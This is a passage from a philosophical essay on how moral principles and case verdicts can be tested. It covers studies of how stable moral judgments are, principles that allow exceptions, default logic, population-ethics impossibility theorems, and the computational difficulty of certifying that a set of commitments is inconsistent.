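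Moore's belief that he has hands is very secure in this comparison, because someone who gave up the external world would have to give up nearly everything else, while someone who gave up morality could still accept physics and trust their eyes. There are also many credible explanations of why moral beliefs might seem true even if they are false, including disgust, self-interest and the influence of powerful groups.

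McPherson sets aside the differences between error theory and other views that revise common-sense morality, but some of those differences help the opponent of utilitarianism. An error theorist can try to explain away every moral belief at once. Utilitarians cannot, because their own principle is a moral belief and, as Smart admitted, may also be a product of upbringing. But utilitarians do have some popular support. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel 2015) cites earlier findings that most people agree, often strongly, that one should take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. The Moorean argument against utilitarianism therefore sets one popular moral belief against another, which makes it weaker than the argument about torturing children.

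### How stable case verdicts are

Someone's verdict on a case deserves less trust if it changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the case, such as the order in which they read cases. Nye cites Liao and colleagues (2012), who asked people whether it is permissible to divert a trolley from five people onto another track, where hitting one person is what saves the five. The answers depended on which similar cases people had considered beforehand.

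Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. In 2015 they reported that making philosophers pause to reflect did not reduce the effect. In the 2012 study, they also found that the order influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone who gives up on verdicts and relies on principles may therefore still be influenced by the order of cases.

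Order effects show that an answer is mistaken, but as Nye notes, they don't show which one. They also don't show how many people would change their answers, since comparing separate groups shows only that the groups differ on average. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested the same people under different presentations, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

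The same two researchers also tested whether people give the same verdict when they judge the same case twice. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), they recruited 461 people online and analysed the answers of the 288 who returned after six to eight days and passed the attention checks both times. Participants read six stories in which someone could save five people by causing one death, and rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". The researchers changed only the characters' names for the second session. The table gives the share of participants who changed their rating at all and the share who moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

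| Story | What would save the five | Changed rating | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Directing poisonous gas towards one worker | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Drawing a shark towards one swimmer | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat to win a guard's help | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smothering a crying baby to avoid discovery by soldiers | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a large man in front of a railroad car | 48% | 10% |
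| Transplant | Killing a patient during surgery for his organs | 30% | 8% |

On average, 14 per cent of participants switched sides on a story, and just over half switched on at least one. If these questions have right answers, anyone who switched was wrong at least once. Since 8 per cent switched on Transplant, at least 4 per cent of the answers about it were wrong, and for Gas the figure is at least 10 per cent. The true figures could be much higher, because these minimums leave out people who gave the same wrong answer twice.

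Changing one's mind for a good reason would not be a concern, so the researchers asked participants back for a third round and analysed 241 of them. People who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again, which suggests wavering more than a considered change of view. Only about 19 per cent of the switches between the first two rounds came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the stories. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also raise the possibility that some switches were errors in using the scale. People who switched on Transplant moved by four and a half points on average, nearly the whole length of the scale, and a few of them may have confused its two ends.

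General moral claims may be no more stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected verdicts on these dilemmas to be less stable than agreement with short moral statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do, but found the two similarly stable on his measures. In another team's data, 10 to 15 per cent of answers to such statements switched sides over one year, and 13 to 20 per cent over two and a half years. Those intervals are far longer than a week, so agreement with the statements may be more stable than verdicts on the dilemmas. But if people mostly waver instead of gradually changing their views, the length of the interval would make little difference.

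This shows little about verdicts that a critic has chosen because they are easy. As Rehren says, sacrificial dilemmas are difficult by design, and none of the six stories is as easy as the question of whether to set a cat on fire. Verdicts on Transplant were the most stable. The switching on Gas does not show that people are also unreliable about gratuitous cruelty. But a stable verdict can be wrong, since Nye's aristocrat might have given the same answer about his peasants all his life. A critic could still ask people for their verdict again a week later and drop any case on which many of them switched.

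### Whether one case changes people's minds

Philosophers who bite the bullet have usually thought about their principles for years. Horne and colleagues tested how judging a single awkward case affects other people's views. In their first experiment, 195 people recruited online read six short stories. Only one group's set included Transplant, as the last story. Everyone then moved a slider to show how far they agreed with several statements, including that, when lives are at stake, people should always use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an answer. About six hours later, 67 of the participants came back and rated the statement about saving lives again.

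Among those who returned, the Transplant group agreed less with the principle than the other group. The gap was 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening, and the Transplant group's ratings did not reliably change between the two sessions. The researchers took this as evidence against a passing emotional effect. Nobody had rated the principle before reading the stories, so the researchers inferred the change of belief from the difference between the groups.

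A second experiment, which began with 373 people and ended with 117 in the analysis, gave the same result. Some participants rated the principle only in the evening, so the morning's question could not have changed their ratings by making them want to look consistent. Among them, those who had read Transplant still agreed less with the principle than the comparison group did. A randomly chosen person from the comparison group had a 67 per cent chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the Transplant group; 50 per cent would mean no difference. Among people who had also rated the principle in the morning, the figure was about 80 per cent.

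About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return. The researchers compared the morning ratings of those who left and those who stayed and found no reliable difference, but with groups this small they could have missed a moderate one. They could not make this comparison for people who were due to give their first rating in the evening. The second experiment repeated the first, and an earlier study by Horne, Powell and Spino (2013) found a large immediate drop after people judged Footbridge. These are not independent confirmations, because two researchers worked on all three experiments.

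A harder problem is what the participants thought the principle meant. The researchers intended "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person, and they think it plausible that people read it that way, but they acknowledge that some participants may not have had such acts in mind. Someone who was thinking of firefighters and lifeboats could agree with the statement, read about the surgeon, and then notice that the statement also covers killing. Their rating would fall even though their moral beliefs had not changed. On Nye's account, clarifying a principle in this way is a proper use of a case. The researchers could distinguish a change in belief from a change in how participants understood the principle by adding "even if this means killing an innocent person" to the statement and seeing whether Transplant still lowered agreement.

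Even if the participants changed their moral beliefs, they may have changed them for the worse. A vivid case could turn people against a true principle as easily as against a false one, and Smart would presumably say this happened here. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a very similar shift, in which the order of cases influenced the principles people endorsed, and they treated it as a bias. People who turn against a principle after reading Transplant have learned something if their verdict about the surgeon is correct; otherwise they have merely been swayed.

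## Principles that allow exceptions

Cephalus could have kept his principle that it is just to pay back what one has received and still agreed that returning the weapons would be unjust. He only had to say that he never meant the principle to hold without exception. Similarly, most people who say that lying is wrong would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and they don't think this refutes their principle.

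Whether a counterexample refutes "lying is wrong" depends on what the sentence means. One permissible lie refutes the claim that every lie is wrong but, like the story of Mary's life-saving adultery, it may not refute a milder claim. Even against an absolute claim, some counterexamples are better than others. The University of Colorado's *The Technique of Counterexamples*, an exercise for an introductory ethics course, rules out "doomsday-style" ones, presumably cases in which only the forbidden act can prevent a catastrophe. Almost any absolute prohibition looks false if obeying it would let the world end, so we learn little about lying from such cases.

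### What "lying is wrong" could mean

"Lying is wrong" condemns every lie if it is an *absolute principle*. As a *pro tanto principle*, it counts lying against an act but allows a lie that saves a life to be right overall, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains. The idea comes mainly from W. D. Ross, who listed several such duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930) and called them *prima facie*, Latin for "at first sight". He apologized for the name, since a duty at first sight may turn out to be no duty at all, for example when a lie is a move in a bluffing game. Ross's duties still count once all the facts are known. If you miss dinner with a friend because you stopped to rescue a child, you had a real reason to turn up, and you owe your friend an explanation.

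Mark Lance and Margaret Little want to allow cases in which the feature doesn't count at all. A *defeasible principle*, in their sense, holds in certain privileged conditions but not outside them. In a blog post about their work, Levine explains the idea with fish eggs. Very few become fish, but an egg becomes a fish unless something intervenes, and knowing this is part of knowing what a fish egg is. Lance and Little think that pain is bad-making in the same way. If the ache in a climber's legs near the summit isn't bad at all, they can treat it as a departure from the normal case and keep the principle.

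Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* gives an account of what makes an exception legitimate. He assumes that whenever lying counts against an act, something explains why, and he calls this the *normative basis* of the reason. Under a *hedged principle*, lying counts against an act except where that basis is missing.

Väyrynen uses two toy theories of lying to illustrate how principles can allow exceptions. On the first, lies are objectionable because they undermine useful practices such as trusting people's word; on the second, because the listener has a right to the truth. In Diplomacy, a board game that is no fun unless the players lie constantly, lies are not objectionable on the first theory if they do no significant damage to trust outside the game, or on the second if the players knew what they were agreeing to. The second theory also allows a parent to lie to a death squad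 agent who is hunting for their daughter, since he has no right to know where she is.

"Lying is wrong" may work like "tigers have stripes", which is true even if some tigers lack them. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, and they can be true even when most members of the group are exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that "snakes are venomous" is true although only 15 per cent of snake species are. If "lying is wrong" is a generic, it can be true even if many lies are permissible.

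| Reading | What "lying is wrong" means | Does one permissible lie refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Every lie is wrong | Yes |
| Pro tanto | Being a lie always counts against an act | No, something else may have counted more |
| Defeasible | In privileged conditions, being a lie counts against an act | No, the conditions may have been unusual |
| Hedged | Being a lie counts against an act wherever the normative basis is present | No, the basis may have been missing |
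| Generic | Lies are wrong in the way that tigers have stripes | No, generics allow exceptions |

Lerner and Leslie also think that people confuse these readings. In one experiment they describe, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. Looking at the pictures, the children said yes 21 per cent of the time when asked whether all *these* gorps had curly hair, but 51 per cent of the time when asked whether all gorps have curly hair. The adults in that study did not make the mistake. But Lerner and Leslie cite other evidence that people often accept false claims like "all ducks lay eggs" because "ducks lay eggs" is true, and they argue that people accept "lying is always wrong" for the same reason.

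If so, a universal principle can seem true in itself merely because it resembles a true generic. That is a problem for Nye's advice to trust the principles that seem most plausible in themselves. He could reply that he wants people to clarify a principle before judging it, and asking "do you really mean every lie?" would be a good start. That question should help adults more than the four-year-olds.

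### How a new fact can withdraw a conclusion

Logicians have worked out how to keep a rule, without contradiction, after it has given the wrong answer. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. In *default logic*, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 and John Horty later adapted into a theory of reasons, a new premise can mean that a conclusion no longer follows, because a default rule takes you from a fact to a conclusion unless something defeats it.

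In *Moral Principles*, Knoks uses a fragment of Horty's system to analyse a conflict between two duties. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you come across a child drowning in a pond. If you save the child, you will miss the dinner. Nair and Horty (2014) use almost the same example in *The Logic of Reasons*. If the rules allowed no exceptions, you ought to go to dinner and you ought to save the child, although you cannot do both. The standard logic of obligation would then imply that you ought to do anything whatsoever.

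The default version needs a list of facts, two rules and a ranking of the rules:

- Promise rule: if you have promised to meet your friend, meet your friend.
- Rescue rule: if a child is drowning, save the child.
- Ranking: in this situation, the rescue rule has priority over the promise rule.

A fact *triggers* a rule if it satisfies the rule's condition. When two triggered rules conflict, the stronger one *outweighs* the weaker. You ought to do whatever follows from the triggered rules that remain. On the way to dinner, the reasoning goes like this:

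1. Before you reach the pond, the only relevant fact is your promise. It triggers the promise rule, and nothing conflicts with it, so you ought to meet your friend.
2. At the pond you learn that a child is drowning. This triggers the rescue rule as well.
3. You cannot follow both rules, so they conflict, and the rescue rule outweighs the promise rule.
4. Only the rescue rule is left. You ought to save the child, and it no longer follows that you ought to meet your friend.

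The promise rule makes your promise a reason to go to dinner, but it doesn't require you to go whatever else happens. At the pond, the promise is still a reason to go, though a weaker one than the child's life. The earlier conclusion that you should go held only until a stronger rule applied, so you can drop it without revising either rule or denying that you made the promise.

Outweighing doesn't cover every exception. Suppose your friend threatened you into promising to go to dinner. If promises always count, you still have some reason to go, and the threat only gives you a stronger reason not to. Knoks finds it more natural to say that you have no reason to go. The threat *undercuts* the promise, so the promise doesn't count at all. Nair and Horty, who take the term from the epistemologist John Pollock, give an example about belief. Eric tells you Tweety is a bird, and then Rachael tells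 you Eric is unreliable. Rachael hasn't given you a reason to think Tweety isn't a bird, but she has taken away your reason to think it is.

To represent this, Knoks lets a rule have an "unless" clause as well as a rank. Let the promise rule hold unless there was a threat, and suppose that the rescue rule holds unless a lifeguard has already reached the child. The same two rules then give different answers as the facts change:

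| Facts | Promise rule | Rescue rule | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised | In force | Not triggered | Meet your friend |
| You promised; a child is drowning | Outweighed | In force | Save the child |
| You promised; a child is drowning; a lifeguard has reached the child | In force | Undercut | Meet your friend |
| You promised under threat | Undercut | Not triggered | Nothing follows |

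In the third row, the lifeguard makes an exception to an exception, and the duty to go to dinner returns.

Knoks also proves that hedged principles give the same reasons and duties as ranked pro tanto principles if you write in an exception for every conflict. For example, instead of ranking the promise rule below the rescue rule, you can change it to "meet your friend if you promised to, unless a child is drowning."

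Anyone can check by hand what follows from a set of facts, rules and rankings, but the logic doesn't establish whether the ranking is right. Knoks says that helping someone doesn't always have priority over keeping a promise. For example, a promise to visit a dying parent plainly matters more than helping a stranger look for their glasses. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) allows further default rules to settle the ranking, but someone has to defend those too. Parent (2026), responding to a concern of Horty's, offers a different logic in which new information can withdraw an obligation. It ranks situations separately by how ideal and how normal they are, and someone has to supply those rankings as well. If you first decide what you ought to do and then choose a ranking that gives that answer, you haven't tested your decision.

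### Pairs of cases

The drowning child case does not refute a pro tanto principle about promises, but other cases could. If a principle holds that a feature always counts against an act, a critic can look for two cases that differ only in that feature. The principle is false if the feature makes no difference or makes the act better.

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels used a famous pair of cases against the view that killing is in itself worse than letting die. Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan, but as he enters, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches the boy drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thought that Jones behaved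 no better than Smith, even though Smith killed his cousin and Jones only let his cousin die.

A checker has to ask whether the cases differ in only one way. Rachels matched the motive, the plan and the outcome. If he had only removed the killing, the boy would have lived, so he replaced it with letting the boy die. The pair therefore tests whether killing is *worse* than letting die. It does not refute the principle that killing always counts against an act, since letting a child drown counts against an act too.

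The checker must also compare the two acts, and Rachels's pair is less decisive here than it seems. People may be judging the men, who are equally wicked, rather than what they did. Smart made a similar point about the sheriff. Both acts are also so terrible that a small difference between them would be hard to notice. A pair in which the feature plainly counted the other way would be better evidence than one in which it seems to make no difference.

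Shelly Kagan raised a more general problem in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Rachels argued that because the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in the bathroom case, it doesn't matter in itself, and so doesn't matter in medicine either. Some of his opponents start from a pair of cases in which killing does seem worse and conclude that it is always worse. Kagan saw no reason to accept their shared assumption that each feature of an act contributes a fixed amount of good or bad, and that the moral status of the act is the sum.

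A moral distinction can matter in some cases and not in others if moral factors multiply rather than add. Suppose that letting someone die scores 10 for badness and killing scores 20, and that we multiply the score by 1 if the victim is innocent and by 0 if he is in the middle of trying to murder you. Killing an innocent person then scores 10 more than letting him die, but both score 0 if the victim is an attacker. Someone who tested only attackers would conclude that the distinction never matters, and someone who tested only innocent people would conclude that it always does. If the scores were added instead, killing would make the same difference in every pair of cases. Malice could have a similar effect to being an attacker, so that the distinction matters for well-meaning doctors but not between two would-be murderers.

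Kagan's objection blocks the inference from the bathroom case to the hospital case. But if Smith and Jones acted equally badly, the principle that killing is *always* worse than letting die is still false, however morally relevant features combine.

### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons generally behave in this irregular way. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from someone and then learn that he stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all. A reason can also reverse. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. *Holism about reasons* is the view that a feature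 may count for something in one context, against it in another, and not at all in a third. If this is true of every feature, no pro tanto principles are true.

Holism is hard to test because the overall verdict may be the same whether or not a reason has reversed. If a crowd enjoys a public torture, a holist can say that the enjoyment makes the torture worse, while a utilitarian can say that it still counts in favour of the torture, but far too little to justify it. Both agree that the torture is wrong, so to find out where they differ, we have to ask them to compare it with an otherwise identical torture that nobody enjoys. Many people think that the enjoyment makes things worse, but a utilitarian might reply that these people are thinking of what such a crowd will do next.

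A defender of principles can also replace the original principle with a better one that describes the feature more precisely. The feature that always counts may be having borrowed something *from its rightful owner*, or having made a promise *freely*. Or the defender can keep the simple principle and add an "unless" clause, as Knoks does for the promise made under threat. In his model, the same rules make a promise count in one case and not in another. So reasons could vary with context even if morality consists of general rules.

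Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, draws the stronger conclusion from holism that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. For particularists, principles are "at best crutches", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. This view risks giving every feature the same moral status. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge discuss the idea that even the colour of someone's shoelaces could matter morally in the right context. A Kantian can accept this if someone has promised to wear black ones, and a utilitarian can if the colour affects the consequences. But if shoelace colour could be a moral reason *in itself*, as cruelty is, it is hard to say why we should expect cruelty, but not shoelace colour, to matter in a new case. Defeasible principles attract people who accept holism because they explain this difference.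 Cruelty counts against an act unless something interferes, while shoelace colour counts only when something special makes it relevant.

### Whether such a principle can be false

A critic will suspect that these principles have no known counterexamples because they have no content. "Lying is wrong unless there is an exception" is consistent with every possible set of moral verdicts, since any permissible lie counts as an exception. The same is true of "whistling on Tuesdays is wrong unless there is an exception", so the lack of counterexamples is no evidence for either principle.

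Lance and Little's principles are the most exposed to this charge. Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, writes that people can revise them to take in exceptional cases, and reports Dancy's complaint that they don't specify which cases are exceptional or why. A defender who can call conditions privileged or not as needed can escape any counterexample. Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, objects instead that the principles cannot plausibly be called true when Lance and Little explain them by appeal to natures and privileged conditions.

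One reply, Väyrynen's, is that every exception needs an explanation. This requirement can produce real tests. Suppose a man lies to his dying friend about whether he looked after her garden, and nobody will ever find out. On the trust theory, nothing counts against the lie because it doesn't damage the practice of trusting people's word, whereas on the rights theory, her right to the truth counts against it. If you think deceiving her was wrong in some way, even if kindness outweighed it, you have a counterexample to the trust theory.

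But the test works only because each theory specifies a basis. Väyrynen defines the basis generally as the property, "whatever it is", that makes lying count against an act when it does. On that definition alone, a hedged principle still has some content, because it implies that such a property exists, and presumably none exists for whistling on Tuesdays. But nobody can use a particular lie to refute the principle until someone says what the property is. Väyrynen is not much troubled by the charge of triviality, because we already manage to tell exceptions from violations. Everyone can see that killing out of curiosity is not an exception to the wrongness of killing, and most people agree that killing in necessary self-defence is one. This is good evidence that people have some idea of the basis, but it doesn't help in the cases where they disagree, which are the ones they want a principle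 for.

Another reply is to list the exceptions in advance. Lerner and Leslie give the example "Lying is always wrong, except when doing so would save an innocent person's life". We can always tell whether a principle like this conflicts with a verdict, so a single case can again refute it, and harmless lies in the board game Diplomacy probably do. A defender may then add games to the list, but the list may never end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, except when the self-defence is excessive, and so on.

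So the defender may also have to limit the number of exceptions. Suppose we describe lies by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the lie saves a life and whether the listener agreed to a game of bluff. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of lie, and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ways of dividing them into wrong and permissible. If a principle says that lying is wrong unless the lie has one of at most three listed features, there are only 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 such principles. Nearly every possible pattern of verdicts would conflict with all of them, so if one fits our verdicts, we have learned something. With no limit on the number or detail of exceptions, some list will fit any pattern. Anyone repairing a principle is tempted to keep adding exceptions, and AI-written definitions can grow in the same way.

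Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, think that right acts must share some pattern. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, which would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common. Dancy replies that people learn the word "bird" from typical birds and then extend it to penguins, even though there is nothing that all birds share. Even if Jackson and his colleagues are correct, it doesn't follow that anyone can write the pattern down, because people might be able to recognize exceptions that they could never have listed.

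### What a checker loses

Socrates needed only one easy verdict to refute the absolute rule that it is always just to pay back what one has received, and Cephalus gave it at once. The case of the mad friend's weapons does not refute the pro tanto version, because Cephalus can say that the debt did count and that the danger counted for more. The stolen book would be a better counterexample. Clearly the book should go back to the library, but it is much harder to tell whether having borrowed it from the thief gives you some small, easily outweighed reason to return it to him. People make overall judgments about acts every day, and rarely have to say how much each feature contributed.

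The logical check is as easy as before. Someone who has never heard of default logic can follow the reasoning at the pond, and can confirm that *if* borrowing from the thief gives no reason to return the book to him, then borrowing doesn't always give such a reason. The moral check is harder, because comparing contributions is harder than judging acts, and people can less easily confirm each other's answers. With a hedged principle, the critic must also get its defender to name the normative basis. With a generic, even a long list of permissible lies may not refute it, and Lerner and Leslie admit that it is difficult to say what would make a moral generic true.

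A critic can make a principle that allows exceptions somewhat easier to test by asking, before presenting any case, what would count as an exception and why. If the defender refuses to answer, no case will refute the principle, but it also won't help a parent with a death squad at the door decide whether the situation is an exception.

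## How a set of moral commitments is shown to be inconsistent

Verdicts on cases can be hard to confirm, so a critic may prefer to derive a contradiction from several things a person already believes. In such a derivation, called a *proof of inconsistency*, every line is one of the person's commitments or follows from earlier lines. The critic doesn't have to accept any of the commitments, and the proof doesn't show which of them is false.

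A good proof uses no more commitments than it needs. A *minimal inconsistent set* is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. Cephalus's three claims about the weapons form one. If we added his belief that he was rich, the set would still be inconsistent but no longer minimal, because giving up that belief wouldn't make the other three claims consistent.

### Three populations

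The best-known example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Derek Parfit published the original argument in 1984. Ng's *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989) derived the same conclusion from two principles, and Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) simplified Parfit's argument to two comparisons.

The argument represents how well someone's life goes by a number. A life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life at all. Consider three populations, which are alike in every respect except welfare:

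| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 1,000,000 more at 1 | 1,101,000 | About 1.1 |
| Z | The same 1,001,000 people as in A+, all at 1.2 | 1,201,200 | 1.2 |

Many people would accept all four of these commitments:

1. *Benign addition*: a population becomes better if everyone in it gains and new people with lives worth living join them.
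2. *Non-anti-egalitarianism*: if two populations contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
3. *Transitivity*: if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
4. Z is not better than A.

A+ is better than A by the first commitment, since the original thousand people each gain a point and the other million have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by the second, since it contains the same people with a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. By transitivity, Z is better than A, which contradicts the fourth commitment.

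Most people accept the fourth commitment because a life at 1.2 is barely worth living. If the same argument works for every happy population, we get what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit regarded the argument as a paradox, while Ng and Huemer accept its conclusion, but all three can agree that the four commitments are inconsistent.

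In Parfit's version, the original people are no better off in A+ than in A. Someone could then deny that A+ is better, since creating extra people doesn't benefit anyone who would have existed anyway. Huemer gives the original people an extra point to block this reply. Even if only they count, A+ is better for all of them.

To prove that the set is minimal, we have to show that any three of the commitments are consistent. We can do this by finding, for each three, a way of ranking populations that satisfies them:

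| Commitment left out | A ranking that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Benign addition | The population with the higher average is better |
| Non-anti-egalitarianism | The population whose best-off member has the higher welfare is better |
| Transitivity | One population is better than another only when benign addition or non-anti-egalitarianism directly implies it |
| Z is not better than A | The population with the higher total is better |

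The second of these rankings is absurd because it ignores everyone except the luckiest person. It still shows that the other three commitments are consistent, since any ranking that satisfies all three proves this, even an implausible one.

### Arrhenius's stronger theorems

Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can reject the fourth commitment and keep the rest. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaced it with something harder to give up. He proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of the following conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

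- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- *Non-Elitism*: it is at least as good for one person at the top to lose slightly if enough people at the bottom thereby rise to the same level.
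- *Weak Non-Sadism*: there is some number of lives of suffering such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those.
- *Weak Quality Addition*: whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

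Ranking populations by total welfare satisfies the first three commitments about A and Z but violates the last condition. For example, a thousand lives at welfare 100 add up to 100,000. A thousand lives at −100 and 200,001 lives at 1 add up to 100,001, so the second population ranks higher under the total view. Enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of suffering. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might still reject this.

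*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) shows that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. The three conditions and the denials of the three conclusions therefore cannot all be true, so the theorem is also a proof of inconsistency.

These proofs are much harder to check than the one about A and Z. The 2011 proof derives further conditions from two of the five, then combines the results in several stages to reach a contradiction. Thomas writes in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* that the notation and proofs "can be formidable". He offers a much shorter version, and in the process corrects an apparent problem with the theorem that Arrhenius himself favours. So a specialist's proof of inconsistency may need another specialist to check it, and most readers have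 to rely on the specialists' judgment.

A proof can also depend on an assumption that is not on the list of commitments. Thornley reports in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that each of Arrhenius's theorems requires a finite series of slight differences in welfare between any two welfare levels. Arrhenius explicitly assumed that there are only finitely many levels between any two, and argued that nothing important depends on this assumption because one can always select levels as close together as one likes.

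But suppose that an excellent life differs in kind from a drab one, so that no finite number of slight improvements could turn one into the other. Any finite series of steps between them would then include at least one that was not slight, and a condition about slight losses would be much less compelling for that step. Thornley says that denying the assumption that slight steps can connect such lives allows a ranking that satisfies all the conditions in each theorem. The inconsistent set therefore includes this assumption as well as the five named conditions. As his title indicates, Thornley also has an impossibility result about risky prospects that does not need the assumption.

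### Why finding is harder than checking

The argument about A and Z takes a few minutes to check, but finding such an argument can take much longer. Suppose a person writes down 100 moral commitments and wants to know whether they are consistent. There are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. At one minute per group, checking around the clock would take about three and a half days for the pairs, nearly four months for the triples, and about seven and a half years for the groups of four.

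Examining every pair and triple may not reveal an inconsistency either. Cephalus's claims are inconsistent together, even though every pair of them is consistent. In the population example, every triple is consistent too, so examining all 161,700 triples would not have revealed the problem.

Finding the proof is harder than these numbers indicate, because the four commitments don't mention A+. Someone could study "better than" and "more equal" for a long time without thinking of a population that connects A to Z. The checker is given A+ and only has to do some arithmetic and apply three principles.

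Bioethicists often assume that common morality is largely consistent. In *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, Brand Ballard (2003) suggests that if it isn't, reflective equilibrium may require more openness to revising common morality than bioethicists admit. Nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of ordinary moral beliefs for consistency. If ordinary people do accept all four commitments about populations, common morality contains at least one inconsistency.

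### Whether inconsistency is easier to certify than consistency

The logic needed to express a moral view determines whether every inconsistency in it has a proof that anyone can check, and whether the view can be shown to be consistent. A defender of the strong thesis might say that inconsistencies always have such proofs and that nobody can show a moral view to be consistent.

*Propositional logic* deals only with whole sentences joined by words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". Let P stand for "A+ is better than A", Q for "Z is better than A+", and R for "Z is better than A". Someone who accepts the four commitments has to accept P, Q, "if P and Q, then R", and "not R". One assignment of truth values that makes the first three true, such as making P, Q and R all true, is enough to certify that they are consistent. Certifying that all four are inconsistent requires showing that none of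 the eight possible assignments makes them all true. A short proof shows this here, but 100 sentence letters would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

In propositional logic, then, consistency always has a short certificate. Worrell (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Resolution*, asks whether inconsistency always has one too. A natural candidate is a proof by *resolution*, a standard method that combines two statements and cancels a letter that appears in one and is negated in the other. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", for example, it derives "Q or R". If repeating this step eventually produces a statement with no letters left, the original statements are inconsistent.

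Some inconsistent sets have no short proof of this kind. Suppose a hospital has promised a private room to each of its patients, but has one room too few. Counting the patients and rooms shows that it cannot keep all its promises, which is an example of what logicians call the pigeonhole principle. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that as such problems get larger, the length of the shortest resolution proof grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Worrell proves that with *n* patients, a resolution proof needs at least 2^(n/21) steps. For 2,100 patients, that is more than 10³⁰ steps, although the list of statements grows only about as fast as the cube of the number of patients.

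The limit applies to the method of proof rather than to the people checking. Haken also notes that a stronger system, extended resolution, has proofs of manageable length for the same problems. Computer scientists do not know whether any system has short proofs for every inconsistent set of propositional statements. Proof length is less of a concern for the inconsistencies philosophers argue about, which usually involve a handful of commitments, than it would be for someone trying to check a large moral code all at once.

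Most moral principles need a richer language, because they are about every act or any two populations. *First-order logic* adds "every", "some" and relations such as "better than", but in this language inconsistency is easier to confirm than consistency. Every inconsistent set of first-order statements has a finite proof of its inconsistency, so a computer that went through all possible proofs in order would eventually find one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide what follows from a set of first-order statements, so none can confirm the consistency of every consistent set. If the computer has run for a year without finding a contradiction, the set may still be inconsistent.

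Some moral views can still be shown to be consistent. Suppose someone holds that "better than" is transitive, that nothing is better than itself, and that for every possible world there is a better one. A computer that tested only finite collections of worlds would never find one that satisfies all three claims, because every finite collection contains a world that no other is better than. But the claims are consistent, because all three are true of the whole numbers if "better than" is read as "larger than".

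The strong thesis is therefore partly right about first-order logic, because every inconsistency has a checkable proof, though the proof may be too long for anyone to read. Some consistent views, however, may never get a certificate of consistency. Such a certificate also gives a view little support by itself, since even the view that ranks outcomes by how well the luckiest person fares has one.

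### From a person's words to a formal proof

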